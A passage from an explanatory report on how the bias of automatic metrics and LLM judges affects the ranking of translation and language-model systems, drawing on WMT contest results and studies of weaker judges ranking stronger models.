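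For example, suppose B's translations are truly 2 points better than A's on a 100-point scale. A study collects 100 human scores for each system, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points, so the study puts B ahead only about 71% of the time. A metric can score thousands of translations, so its averages have almost no random error. It will order the pair correctly nearly every time if its bias takes 1 point off B's lead, and incorrectly nearly every time if its bias takes off 3 points. A metric's error rate over many pairs is therefore mostly the share of pairs on which its bias favors the worse system by more than the true gap.

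Wei and Jia tested this on 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English in the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2019. They resampled the translations and human scores to simulate repeated evaluations, then separated errors due to bias from those due to chance. BERTScore ordered 10.2% of the pairs differently from the human scores. With unlimited translations and noise-free human scores, it would still get 8.6% wrong. For BLEU the figures were 14.1% and 12.7%, so a larger test set would have helped either metric very little. On a collection of summaries by 17 systems, ROUGE disagreed with the human order on 29.6% of pairs, and nearly all of this was also bias.

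Human evaluators would need about 600 judgments per system to match BERTScore's accuracy on the translations. Even a "perfect annotator", who gives every translation the average score people would give it, would need about 300. The perfect annotator can still misjudge a system because its translations vary in quality, and a small sample may contain too many good or bad ones.

The comparison depends on the human scores being unbiased, which Wei and Jia assume. Most came from crowdworkers and researchers, and professional linguists sometimes rate translations differently. Wei and Jia cite Freitag and colleagues (2021), who found that metrics agreed with professional linguists more closely than crowdworkers did, so crowd scores may well be biased too. The "true" order in the simulation is also just the order in the full set of human scores, so some of the 8.6% may be mistakes in that order rather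 than in BERTScore's.

BERTScore also found a statistically significant difference in more than half of the pairs where the human scores did not. This shows that its scores are steady, but a biased metric can find a significant difference in the wrong direction. BERTScore is useful for ranking only if its bias is small for the systems being compared, and a figure from 2016–2019 isn't enough to establish that for later systems.

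### How much bias a ranking can withstand

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, work out when bias changes a ranking. They consider tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, or either wins or loses a comparison. Three numbers describe how a judge treats a system:

- b is the system's true score, the share of its answers that are right.
- p is the probability that the judge accepts a right answer.
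- q is the probability that the judge rejects a wrong answer.

The judge bias is the score the judge gives on average minus the true score:

JB = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Wrong answers that the judge accepts raise the score by (1 − q)(1 − b), and right answers that it rejects lower it by (1 − p)b. For systems A and B, the difference between the judge's average scores is

(b_B − b_A) + (JB_B − JB_A)

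If the bias is the same for both systems, the second bracket is zero and the measured gap equals the true gap. If B is better, the order reverses when A's bias exceeds B's by more than the true gap. In the example with 1,000 prompts, B's true win rate was 60% and A's was 40%, a gap of 20 points. The judge with equal accuracy on both sides gave A 7 points too many and B 7 too few, which cut the gap to 6. The other judge was off by 12 points each way, a total of 24, which put A ahead by 4.

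Dorner and colleagues also show that, given enough data, the order will be right if the true scores of all the systems are at least ε apart and the bias on each system is smaller than ε/2 in either direction. If systems are at least 4 points apart, for instance, a bias of less than 2 points on each can't change the order. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a larger bias is harmless if it is equal on all systems.

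A bias that varies with quality can also be harmless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the formula to show that a system's expected score from the judge is

(p + q − 1)b + (1 − q)

A judge that accepts 90% of right answers (p = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (q = 0.7) will, on average, give a system with a true score of 80% a score of 78%, and one with a true score of 60% a score of 66%. It underrates the better system by 2 points and overrates the worse one by 6. Dorner and colleagues warn that this pattern can easily disturb a ranking. But if p and q are the same for all systems and add up to more than 1, the pattern only compresses the expected scores. Here the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the order stays the same.

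The judge can reverse the order when its error rates differ between systems. Suppose a third system gets 75% of its answers right, but its mistakes are more plausible, so the judge rejects only half of them while still accepting 90% of its right answers. Its expected score is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 80%, which puts it above the system with a true score of 80% and a judged score of 78%.

Real judges produce such distortions. Lee and colleagues compared judges with human votes on six early Chatbot Arena models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six. In further tests, other judges' raw verdicts sometimes ranked the models differently from the human votes. The judges were newer than all the models they graded, so a judge's bias can distort a ranking even when the judge isn't grading newer models.

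### When the judge's own answers are the key

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can rank stronger systems in exactly the wrong order. In their case, the questions are yes-or-no, and the judge scores each system by how often it gives the same answer as the judge. Suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. System A answers those 70 and 10 more correctly, and system B answers those 70 and 20 more correctly. When the judge and a system are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so A matches the judge on 90 questions and B matches it on 80. The judge therefore ranks A above B, even though B is more accurate.

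On the 70 questions, both systems match the judge and get full marks. On the other 30, the judge is wrong. Each question has only two possible answers, so a system that answers incorrectly matches the judge and gets the mark, and one that answers correctly doesn't.

| System | True score | Matches on the judge's 70 right answers | Matches on its 30 wrong answers | Score from the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
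| A | 80 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A perfect system | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A system with a true score of b gets 70 + (100 − b) from this judge, so each extra right answer lowers its judged score by one mark. The judge therefore reverses the order of any number of systems, as long as each is right wherever the judge is right.

That assumption is strong, though it has some empirical support. Mania and Sra (2020), cited by Dorner and colleagues, observed that when one classifier is more accurate than another on real data, it tends to be at least as good on nearly every example. But the reversal depends on this overlap. Suppose the judge and the true scores stay the same, but A and B make their mistakes independently of the judge's. A would then be right on 80% of the 70 questions the judge gets right, which is 56, and wrong on 20% of the 30 it gets wrong, which is 6. It would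 match the judge on 62 questions. B would match it on 63 + 3 = 66, so the order would be correct.

The reversal is weaker when questions have more than two possible answers, because two wrong answers no longer have to match. Suppose A and B each match the judge on half of the questions that they and the judge get wrong. Then A gets 70 + 10 = 80 and B gets 70 + 5 = 75, so the order is still wrong but the gap is half as large.

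Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They scored Claude Sonnet using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the key. They also scored fictitious versions of Claude Sonnet, with enough wrong answers corrected to raise its accuracy by 5% or 10%. With this key, GPT-4 gets 100%, and a model that answers every question correctly gets 84%.

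A more realistic test used Llama-3 70B, which had 79% accuracy, to rank the ten best MMLU models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting order was heavily distorted, though not fully reversed. Llama was one of the ten and necessarily came first.

In another simulation on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used a judge that was much less accurate than Llama. It gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, but it ranked the models almost perfectly, better than Llama did. Llama's mistakes distorted the ranking more because they were not random, and the models it ranked were likely to share some of them.

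Judging open-ended answers differs from these cases because the judge can read an answer and its reasoning before deciding. It may recognise a right answer that it would not have found. Return to the 100 yes-or-no questions, and suppose the judge still marks the 70 it can answer correctly. On the other 30, it now accepts a share u of right answers and a share v of wrong ones. A, with 10 right and 20 wrong, gets 10u + 20v marks on these questions. B, with 20 right and 10 wrong, gets 20u + 10v. B's lead is

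(20u + 10v) − (10u + 20v) = 10(u − v)

So B comes out ahead if, on the questions the judge can't answer itself, it accepts right answers (u) more often than wrong ones (v). Scoring against its own answers is the opposite extreme, where u is 0 and v is 1. A judge with u = 0.55 and v = 0.45 is barely better than guessing on these questions, but it would still put B 1 point ahead, which would give the right order with enough questions.

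The more a real judge relies on its own solutions, the closer it comes to the extreme case. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, judges fall somewhere between comparing answers with their own and recognising good ones, since most wrongful rejections on hard problems involved no mistake in the judge's own solution. The full reversal is better evidence of what can go wrong when a weaker model supplies a fixed answer key than of what usually happens when a model judges essays or proofs. But a judge that does worse than chance on hard questions, as the reward models in the KUDGE benchmark did, could reverse an order without using its own answers as the key.

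### What a high agreement rate guarantees

Developers often defend a judge by reporting its agreement with human experts. In the notation used above, agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is right:

r = bp + (1 − b)q

The judge is then wrong on a share 1 − r of the answers. If all its mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts, the bias is 1 − r. If all of them are right answers that it rejects, the bias is −(1 − r). In the worst case, the judge overrates the worse system by 1 − r and underrates the better one by the same amount. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only if the true gap is larger than

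2(1 − r)

Zheng and colleagues reported about 85% agreement between GPT-4 and experts on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat assistants. A judge with that rate of agreement on each system is certain to rank two systems correctly only if their scores differ by more than 30 points. Suppose B gets 80% of its answers right and A gets 55% right. If the judge wrongly rejects 15 of every 100 answers from B and wrongly accepts 15 of every 100 from A, B's score falls to 65% and A's rises to 70%. The judge then ranks A first, although it judges 85% of each system's answers correctly and B is 25 points better.

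Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order of two systems that are 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% on each system. A 99% average over many systems isn't enough, because the judge could be much less accurate on one of the two.

This is a worst case, so it gives little indication of how often a judge with 85% agreement gets the order wrong. It requires nearly all the mistakes on one system to raise its score and nearly all those on the other to lower its score. If the mistakes fall in similar proportions on both systems, a judge with a far lower agreement rate can still rank them correctly, as the 60% accurate judge on MMLU did. But the bound means that a high agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In the yes-or-no example, the judge agreed with the truth on 70% of both systems' answers and still reversed their order.

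The judge's agreement rate can also depend on which system it grades. On yes-or-no questions, agreement equals the judge's own accuracy for every system. With more options, the judge and the system can give different wrong answers to the same question, and the judge then correctly marks the system wrong without knowing the right answer. This raises its agreement above its accuracy by an amount that depends on the system, so a rate measured on older systems may not apply to new ones.

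Existing debiasing methods use human labels to estimate the judge's bias on each system and subtract it. But Dorner and colleagues derive a limit on how many labels a judge can save with these methods.

### Why near-equal systems are the hardest case

When two systems are nearly equal, random error takes many more prompts to average out, and a tiny bias can reverse the order. Suppose B is better than A on 52% of prompts instead of 60%. A judge that is right 65% of the time, whichever system is better, gives B an expected 50.6% of wins. It needs about 25,000 prompts, instead of 1,000, to find the right order 97% of the time. If the judge is right 64% of the time when B is better and 66% when A is, B's expected share falls to 49.6%, and adding prompts will not correct the order. When B was better on 60% of prompts, it took a much larger imbalance in the judge's accuracy to reverse the order.

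Better human evaluation removes only part of the problem. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a difference of 1 point between translation systems would take at least 10,000 judgments, even from their perfect annotator. The top five Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were within 3 points of one another. The 10,000 judgments are needed for statistical significance, and a smaller study can often pick the better system without proving that it is better. If the true quality of a system's translations has a standard deviation of 20 points, 1,000 perfect judgments per system would correctly order two systems 1 point apart about 87% of the time. The gold ranking of such a pair still has a considerable chance of being wrong, so when an evaluator disagrees with it, either could be wrong.

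Different judges often disagree about which of several close systems is best. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Differences between the judges added a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 points to a model's score, while competitive models are often less than 0.5 points apart. The different winners show that the judges differed in which models they preferred, not only in how harsh they were overall. The problem was less severe on another benchmark, MindEval, where four of the five judges produced the same order.

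Choosing the slightly worse of two near-equal systems does little harm to someone who only needs a good one. The mistake matters more to researchers trying to improve a system because, as Wei and Jia point out, many new techniques bring only small gains. If an evaluation can't detect those gains, researchers can't tell which techniques are worth keeping.

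## Have translation metrics kept up with better translation systems?

Machine translation has the longest record of evaluators grading systems that keep improving. Since 2008, WMT has run a yearly contest in which metrics and people score the same translations from new systems, and the organisers compare the scores. Many of these metrics were trained on ratings of older, worse systems, so if that difference in quality seriously harms rankings, the contest results should show it.

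### Training on bad translations and testing on good ones

Sellam and colleagues simulated several years of drift with translations from a single year. They used translations into English from WMT 2017, each with 15 human scores, so the ratings contained little noise. They sorted the translations by rating into ten equal groups, from the worst (group 1) to the best (group 10). They kept a translation from group B in the training data with probability 1/B^α and in the test data with probability 1/(11 − B)^α.

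The number α is called the *skew factor*, and at α = 0 the data is unchanged. At α = 3, the most extreme setting, the training data keeps all of the worst group, 1/8 of the next and 1/27 of the one after. That leaves 11.9% of the original 5,344 records, more than four fifths of them from the worst group. The test data has the opposite skew, so the metric learns almost entirely from bad translations and is then tested on excellent ones.

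Sellam and colleagues trained one version of BLEURT directly on these ratings and another on synthetic data first, then on the ratings. To make the synthetic data, they altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing words, dropping words, or translating the text into another language and back. This produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered texts. For each pair, the network learned to predict quantities that need no human rater, such as the BERTScore between the two texts and whether one logically follows from the other.

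Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT's agreement with human ratings fell sharply as the training data became more skewed. It was lower than BERTScore's at α = 1 and lower than BLEU's from α = 1.5. With the synthetic stage, it stayed higher than both until α = 3. A plausible reason is that the altered passages range from nearly perfect to badly damaged, so the network trains on good text before it trains on any ratings.

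Part of the collapse may be due to the training set shrinking as α rises, since a network trained on about 640 examples would struggle even if they were a fair sample. The experiment also doesn't show how many systems the metric would have put in the wrong order, because it measured agreement on single translations.

Skewing the test data lowered the agreement of every metric, including BLEU, which isn't trained on ratings that could become outdated. Sellam and colleagues mention the common explanation that good translations are closer in quality and therefore harder to tell apart. A metric may therefore do worse on newer systems because their translations are harder to rank, rather than because its training data is outdated.

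### Strong systems or similar systems?

The organisers of the 2019 contest had also noticed that metrics agreed less with human judgments when comparing only the best systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that these correlations are unstable for any small group of systems of similar quality, wherever they stand in the ranking.

By contrast, one very bad system inflates the correlation, as System C did in the earlier example. In the 2024 contest, experts counted errors in 19 sets of English-to-German translations. Eighteen sets received between 1.58 and 5.07 penalty points per passage, while the set from a weak system called MSLC received 13.46. A metric that gave MSLC a low score and all the others the same higher score would have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the experts' scores, although it could not order any of the 153 pairs among the other 18 systems. The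 organisers left MSLC out when they evaluated the metrics.

### The first large test on language models

By 2024, general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were among the best translators in the competition. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* whether metrics could still assess such systems. For three language pairs (English to German, English to Latin American Spanish, and Japanese to Chinese), they had professional translators or trained raters mark errors under the MQM protocol, but only for the systems with the best automatic scores.

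To compare each metric's ranking with the human one, they used *soft pairwise accuracy*. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts a pair as right or wrong even if the human scores are practically tied. The soft version runs a significance test on both sets of scores and compares the resulting p-values:

score for a pair = 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Here a p-value near 0 means that system A is reliably better, a value near 1 means that B is, and 0.5 means that the data give no evidence for either. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.04, the metric scores 0.98. If the metric ranks the wrong system higher, with a p-value of 0.97, it scores 0.05. When the human p-value is 0.5, a metric with a p-value near 0 or 1 scores about 0.5. A metric's final score is its average over all pairs.

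The table shows the results for some of the 26 metrics, with the years of the WMT ratings they learned from.

| Metric | Training ratings | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCOMET | earlier years | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.890 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 2015–2022 | 0.874 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| COMET-22 | 2017–2019 | 0.879 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| BLEURT-20 | 2015–2019 | 0.881 | 0.695 | 0.887 |
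| GEMBA-ESA (prompted judge) | none | 0.793 | 0.838 | 0.908 |
| chrF | none | 0.750 | 0.581 | 0.767 |
| BLEU | none | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 |
| Sentinel-cand (reads only the translation) | 2017–2022 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.610 |

COMET-22 and BLEURT-20 can be used to test for quality drift because they were trained on WMT ratings that stop in 2019, before any of the language models in the contest existed. Both still averaged 0.82 over the three language pairs, compared with 0.86 for XCOMET and 0.66 for BLEU. Their rankings were therefore still useful after five years of progress in translation, and no worse than those of BLEU and chrF. But GEMBA-ESA, which was not trained on any ratings, averaged slightly higher, at 0.85.

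Freitag and colleagues report no problems with trained neural metrics on translations by language models. Most metrics ranked similarly when judged against a separate human evaluation, which covered nine language pairs and used a different rating method. On one of the contest's special test sets, which covers more than 100 linguistic phenomena, metrics even detected errors more accurately in translations by language models than in those by older translation networks.

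The results for Sentinel-cand make this conclusion a little less reassuring. It is designed to read only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. Yet it did almost as well as XCOMET on the Spanish translations. A metric can apparently rank these systems by how their output reads, so ranking them well doesn't prove that a metric checks the meaning. On Japanese to Chinese, Sentinel-cand fell to 0.61 while the best metrics stayed near 0.9, so the best metrics must have used more than how the output reads for that language pair.

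The yearly contest also favors trained metrics, since they learn from earlier WMT ratings and grade similar text. Freitag and colleagues cite a study of biomedical translations in which trained metrics appeared overfitted to the WMT domains. The language pair seems to matter too. GEMBA-ESA did better than XCOMET on Spanish and Chinese but much worse on German. Trained metrics may have been at a disadvantage on the Spanish and Chinese pairs because no ratings existed to train them on those pairs.

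### When old and new metrics changed places

The 2025 contest was harder. The organisers used a program to pick source texts that are difficult to translate, lengthened the passages to roughly 100 words, and covered 16 language pairs, including Bhojpuri and Maasai. For 14 pairs, annotators marked the errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 evaluators with these judgments. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, averaged over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The middle column covers only translation systems unlikely to have been tuned to score well on a metric. The last column shows accuracy on pairs of translations of the same passage.

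| Evaluator | All systems | Untuned systems | Single passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted judge) | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (o3 as judge, with reference) | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 (prompted judge) | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity to reference) | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
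| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 (reference-free) | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

COMET-22's average score fell from 0.82 in 2024 to 0.71, while chrF's rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The new way of measuring accuracy did not cause this reversal, because chrF also beat COMET-22 on ordinary pairwise accuracy, ordering 78.3% of the pairs correctly compared with 70.1%. GPT-4.1 ordered 84.9% correctly.

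Two of the results suggest that this is not the quality drift that Sellam and colleagues feared, although it looks like it. MetricX-25 did no better than COMET-22, even though it was trained on ratings up to 2023 and is built on a much newer network. If outdated ratings were the main problem, it should have had a clear advantage. COMET-22's deficit to chrF also shrank from 8 points to less than 2 when Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that developers had probably tuned towards a metric. The remaining systems were mostly general language models and public translation services, so COMET-22 did better on a set that still contained very strong translators.

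The two contests also used different languages, texts and rating methods, so the drop from 0.82 to 0.71 does not reliably show how much the metrics declined. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the difficult sources, longer passages and wider range of languages may all have contributed. There were also fewer passages per language pair, which makes every result noisier.

The models prompted as judges also took part as translators, so they give some direct evidence about weaker evaluators. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate judge, but human evaluators preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations to those of the other models in most language pairs. Among the small models, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.667 as a judge and Aya Expanse 8B only 0.576, although automatic scores put Aya far ahead of Qwen as a translator into Egyptian Arabic. Mistral 7B, the worst translator in that ranking, scored 0.527 as a judge. Translation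 skill seems to help a model judge translations, but it does not alone determine which models judge best.

A translation model's own probabilities were a poor measure of translation quality. One entry, UvA-MT, scored translations by the probability that a 12-billion-parameter model assigned to them. The same model had also competed as a translation system. The metric's accuracy was 0.466, lower than the 0.509 of a control metric that uses only the source text and so cannot distinguish between systems. This fits the earlier results for Prism-src, another metric based on model probabilities.

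### An automatic ranking that people overturned

In August 2025, before the human ratings were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, published an automatic ranking of the competing translators. They described it as provisional. For most languages it combined three trained metrics with two prompted judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. To put the five on a common scale, they converted each system's score as follows and then averaged the results with equal weight:

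z = (score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

The automatic ranking at WMT25 put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system with 7 billion parameters, first in every language pair but one. In the final results, published in November in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators placed it considerably below the best systems, although it often won among the smaller, openly available ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 of the 16 language pairs, so the automatic ranking had the wrong system in first place in at least 13 of them.

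Gemini had ranked eighth of 37 systems in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic and second for Czech. The individual scores show which evaluators were responsible for these placements. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Evaluator | Arabic, Shy-hunyuan | Arabic, Gemini | Czech, Shy-hunyuan | Czech, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
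| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.6 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in both languages, while both judges scored Gemini higher, though Command A's margin in Czech was very small. The trained metrics outnumbered the judges, and the scaling increased their influence further. In Arabic, XCOMET put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead by 0.72 units of z, while GPT-4.1's seemingly large 9.5-point lead for Gemini, on a 100-point scale, came to only 0.33. Kocmi and colleagues had warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking.

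English to Bhojpuri was the only language pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not come first. The organisers did not trust neural metrics for such a low-resource language and used only chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words. Gemini ranked first on chrF++, and Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked 21st of 35. That low rank may partly reflect a real weakness in Bhojpuri, so it does not prove that chrF++ would have corrected the other rankings.

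A metric can choose the wrong winner and still have high pairwise accuracy. Suppose it ranks 18 systems perfectly except that it puts the sixth-best first. It gets only 5 of the 153 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 97%. This metric would be useful for judging roughly where each system stands, but not for finding the best one.

The automatic ranking also determined which systems people rated. The organisers could not afford human ratings for all of them, so they selected the eight small open systems with the highest automatic scores, then added the highest-scoring of the rest, usually until they had 18. If the metrics wrongly ranked a good system near the bottom, people never rated it and so could not correct the mistake. According to Lavie and colleagues, the selection also let through systems that had produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian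 Arabic, because the metrics had not flagged a serious problem.

### Where human ratings stop settling the order

Metrics can only be tested as precisely as people can rate the translations, and the best translations now contain few errors. In the 2024 Spanish evaluation, GPT-4 averaged 0.12 penalty points per passage, and the runner-up, Unbabel's Tower 70B, averaged 0.20. The experts annotated 622 passages, so the total difference was about 50 points, the equivalent of ten major errors. A few annotators could have eliminated that difference by judging a few phrases more strictly.

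The ratings of single passages show the same lack of resolution. A control metric that reads only the source gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right only when the human scores are tied. It was right on 68.0% of the Spanish pairs, so the experts had scored that share of pairs as ties. The best metric in the contest reached 68.9%, so these results can barely separate a good metric from a useless one on single passages.

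A mistake in the instructions can also shift a human ranking. For the German and Spanish speech passages in 2024, annotators compared the translations with an automatic transcript that contained errors. This penalised the human translators, who had worked from a correct version, and the system Dubformer, which had used the audio. Across all the German passages, the better of the two human translations ranked sixth. Excluding the speech passages and averaging the remaining scores again moves it to second, and moves Claude 3.5 from twelfth to fifth. A metric that agreed perfectly with the published ranking would have reproduced the effects of the mistake.

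Kocmi and colleagues report that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs in 2025. For English to Russian, the ratings could only place the human translation somewhere from 9th to 11th of 19. The ranking alone doesn't show whether professional translators really did worse than the best machines on these texts or annotators overlooked errors in fluent machine output.

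Whether metrics have become as reliable as human evaluators depends on the errors they have to find. In most language pairs, the 2025 organisers had two people rate each translation. Lavie and colleagues used the first rating to identify catastrophic translations, those scoring below 10 out of 100, and checked how well the second person and the metrics detected them. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent.

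| Target language | Second annotator | GPT-4.1 | COMET-22 | Source-only control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 79 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 74 | 42 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 39 | 30 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 54 | 44 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| Russian | 13 | 15 | 12 | 13 |

People far outperformed the metrics in Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where many of the failed translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script. COMET-22 reached 79% in Arabic, but the control metric reached 76% without seeing any translations, because so many of them were catastrophic.

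In Icelandic, Estonian and Russian, GPT-4.1 agreed with the first annotator about as well as the second annotator did, or better. This parity is weak because in Russian neither did noticeably better than the control, so the annotators hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic. Ratings this inconsistent cannot be used to show that a metric is better than a person.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a metric's lead must be before human evaluation is likely to confirm it. If two systems' average GPT-4.1 scores differ by 1.5 points, there is an 80% chance that the difference is statistically significant in GPT-4.1's own scores. The lead has to be 6.1 points for an 80% chance that human scores also show a significant difference in the same direction. The corresponding leads are 0.0041 and 0.017 for COMET-22, on its own scale, and 0.87 and 3.0 for BLEU. A new system's 3-point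 lead in GPT-4.1's scores is therefore probably significant in those scores, but its developer can't be fairly sure that a human evaluation of this size would confirm the improvement.

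## Do weaker language models rank stronger ones correctly?

Most tests of language-model judges have a strong model grade weaker ones, so a good result doesn't show how well a judge ranks models stronger than itself. Very few studies set out to test this, but several publish enough scores to tell which of the ranked models beat the judge at the task.

### A weak judge that has the answers

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had nine models answer 400 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Thirteen judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, using a list of accepted answers. People marked the same answers and agreed with one another so closely that their marks can be treated as correct.

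One of the judges, Mistral 7B, was also one of the nine models being judged. By the human marks, it answered 60.75% of the questions correctly. Six of the other eight models did better, including GPT-4 Turbo with 91.5%. As a judge, Mistral 7B was far too lenient, giving the models scores 5 to 18 points higher than the human marks. It still put GPT-4 Turbo first and ordered 33 of the 36 pairs of models as people did.

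The table compares it with four other judges. Scott's π measures how well a judge agrees with people on single answers. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The pair counts are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Agreement on single answers (π) | Pairs in the right order, of 36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 32 |
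| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 33 |
| Text search | 0.64 | 35 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 29 |

The text search is a simple program that accepts any response containing one of the listed answers. It has no other information about trivia, yet it got only one pair wrong. Its accuracy evidently came mostly from the list, so this experiment supports using weaker judges only when they are given the correct answers.

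Thakur and colleagues conclude that Mistral 7B ranked the models as well as GPT-4 Turbo and better than the larger Llama judges. They based this on rank correlations averaged over five random subsets of six models each. Over all nine models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo each ordered one more pair of models correctly than Mistral 7B. These differences are too small to rank the judges.

Gemma 2B shows that a judge can be too weak even with the answers available. It ranked GPT-4 Turbo fourth, although people scored that model nearly 8 points above the runner-up. It underrated GPT-4 Turbo by 11 points and overrated all four base models, which have had no chat training, by 7 to 17 points. Mistral 7B's leniency also varied, but it mostly favoured weaker models, which narrowed the gaps without changing the order much. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that a judge's verdicts are enough to recover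 the ranking if the judge behaves the same way towards every system and there are only two possible marks. With three or more, consistent behaviour is not enough.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude judge about 3,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, some of which included the stronger GPT-4. There was no answer key, so they checked the verdicts against users' votes. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 83% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for Claude, compared with 87% when GPT-4 was the judge. But the two weaker judges picked a winner less often, because a verdict that changed when the answers swapped places counted as a tie. The comparisons they did decide were probably easier. In a separate test on MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the least evenly matched.

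Judges that are better at assessing single answers are not always better at ranking models. The text search agreed with people much less than Llama 3 70B did but ranked the models slightly better. In the study by Han and Kim, however, the two low-cost judges that ranked the systems best also agreed with individual votes more closely than two larger Claude models did.

### Judges from the previous half-year

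*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests judges on newer models without an answer key. For each new half-year group of models, the candidate judges are the three strongest models from the previous group, and the test problems are ones that all three solved. The study picks the candidate that best predicts each older model's ability when that model is left out of the calibration.

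The judge compares new models with older ones on up to 100 problems, reading each pair of correct solutions in both orders and naming the one that it thinks came from the more capable model. If it prefers the new model w times out of n, the study calculates the log-odds

ℓ = log[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]

and estimates the new model's ability as

θ_new = θ_old + ℓ / k

Here k is the judge's sensitivity, which the study estimates by having the judge compare older models whose abilities are known. Suppose the judge prefers a new model to an old one with ability 1.0 in 79 of 100 comparisons, and k is 1.5. Then ℓ is log(80/22) = 1.29, and the new model's estimated ability is 1.0 + 1.29/1.5 = 1.86. The final estimate combines the results from all the older models.

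The abilities come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates problem difficulty and model ability together. Each new model's true ability comes from harder problems that the judge never sees. The scale has no natural unit, but the best models of early 2025 and early 2026 are roughly one unit apart.

This procedure had an average error of 0.26, much lower than other ways of using the same solutions. When the judge instead scored each solution from 1 to 10, the error was 1.01. Predictions from simple features, such as length and hedging words, had an error of 0.86. Both errors were closer to the 1.37 of the baseline, which assigns every new model the average ability of the old ones.

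A problem about the energy levels of a quantum system suggests why comparing solutions works better than scoring them separately. GPT-OSS 20B recalled the standard result, while the much stronger GLM 5.2 derived it. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, gave both solutions 6 out of 10, but it preferred GLM 5.2's, whichever solution came first, because it included a derivation. The judge missed a mistake in that derivation. It picked the stronger model because of the kind of solution that strong models tend to write, without checking the solution properly.

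These judges were weaker than the models they assessed in some subjects but not in others. The next table gives the results for early 2026. "Stronger" means the new model has a higher estimated ability than the judge in that subject.

| Subject | Judge | Judge's ability | New models stronger than the judge | Error with judge | Error of baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.01 | 8 of 8 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
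| Coding | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.07 | 6 of 8 | 0.11 | 1.64 |
| Science | MiniMax M2 | 1.24 | 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
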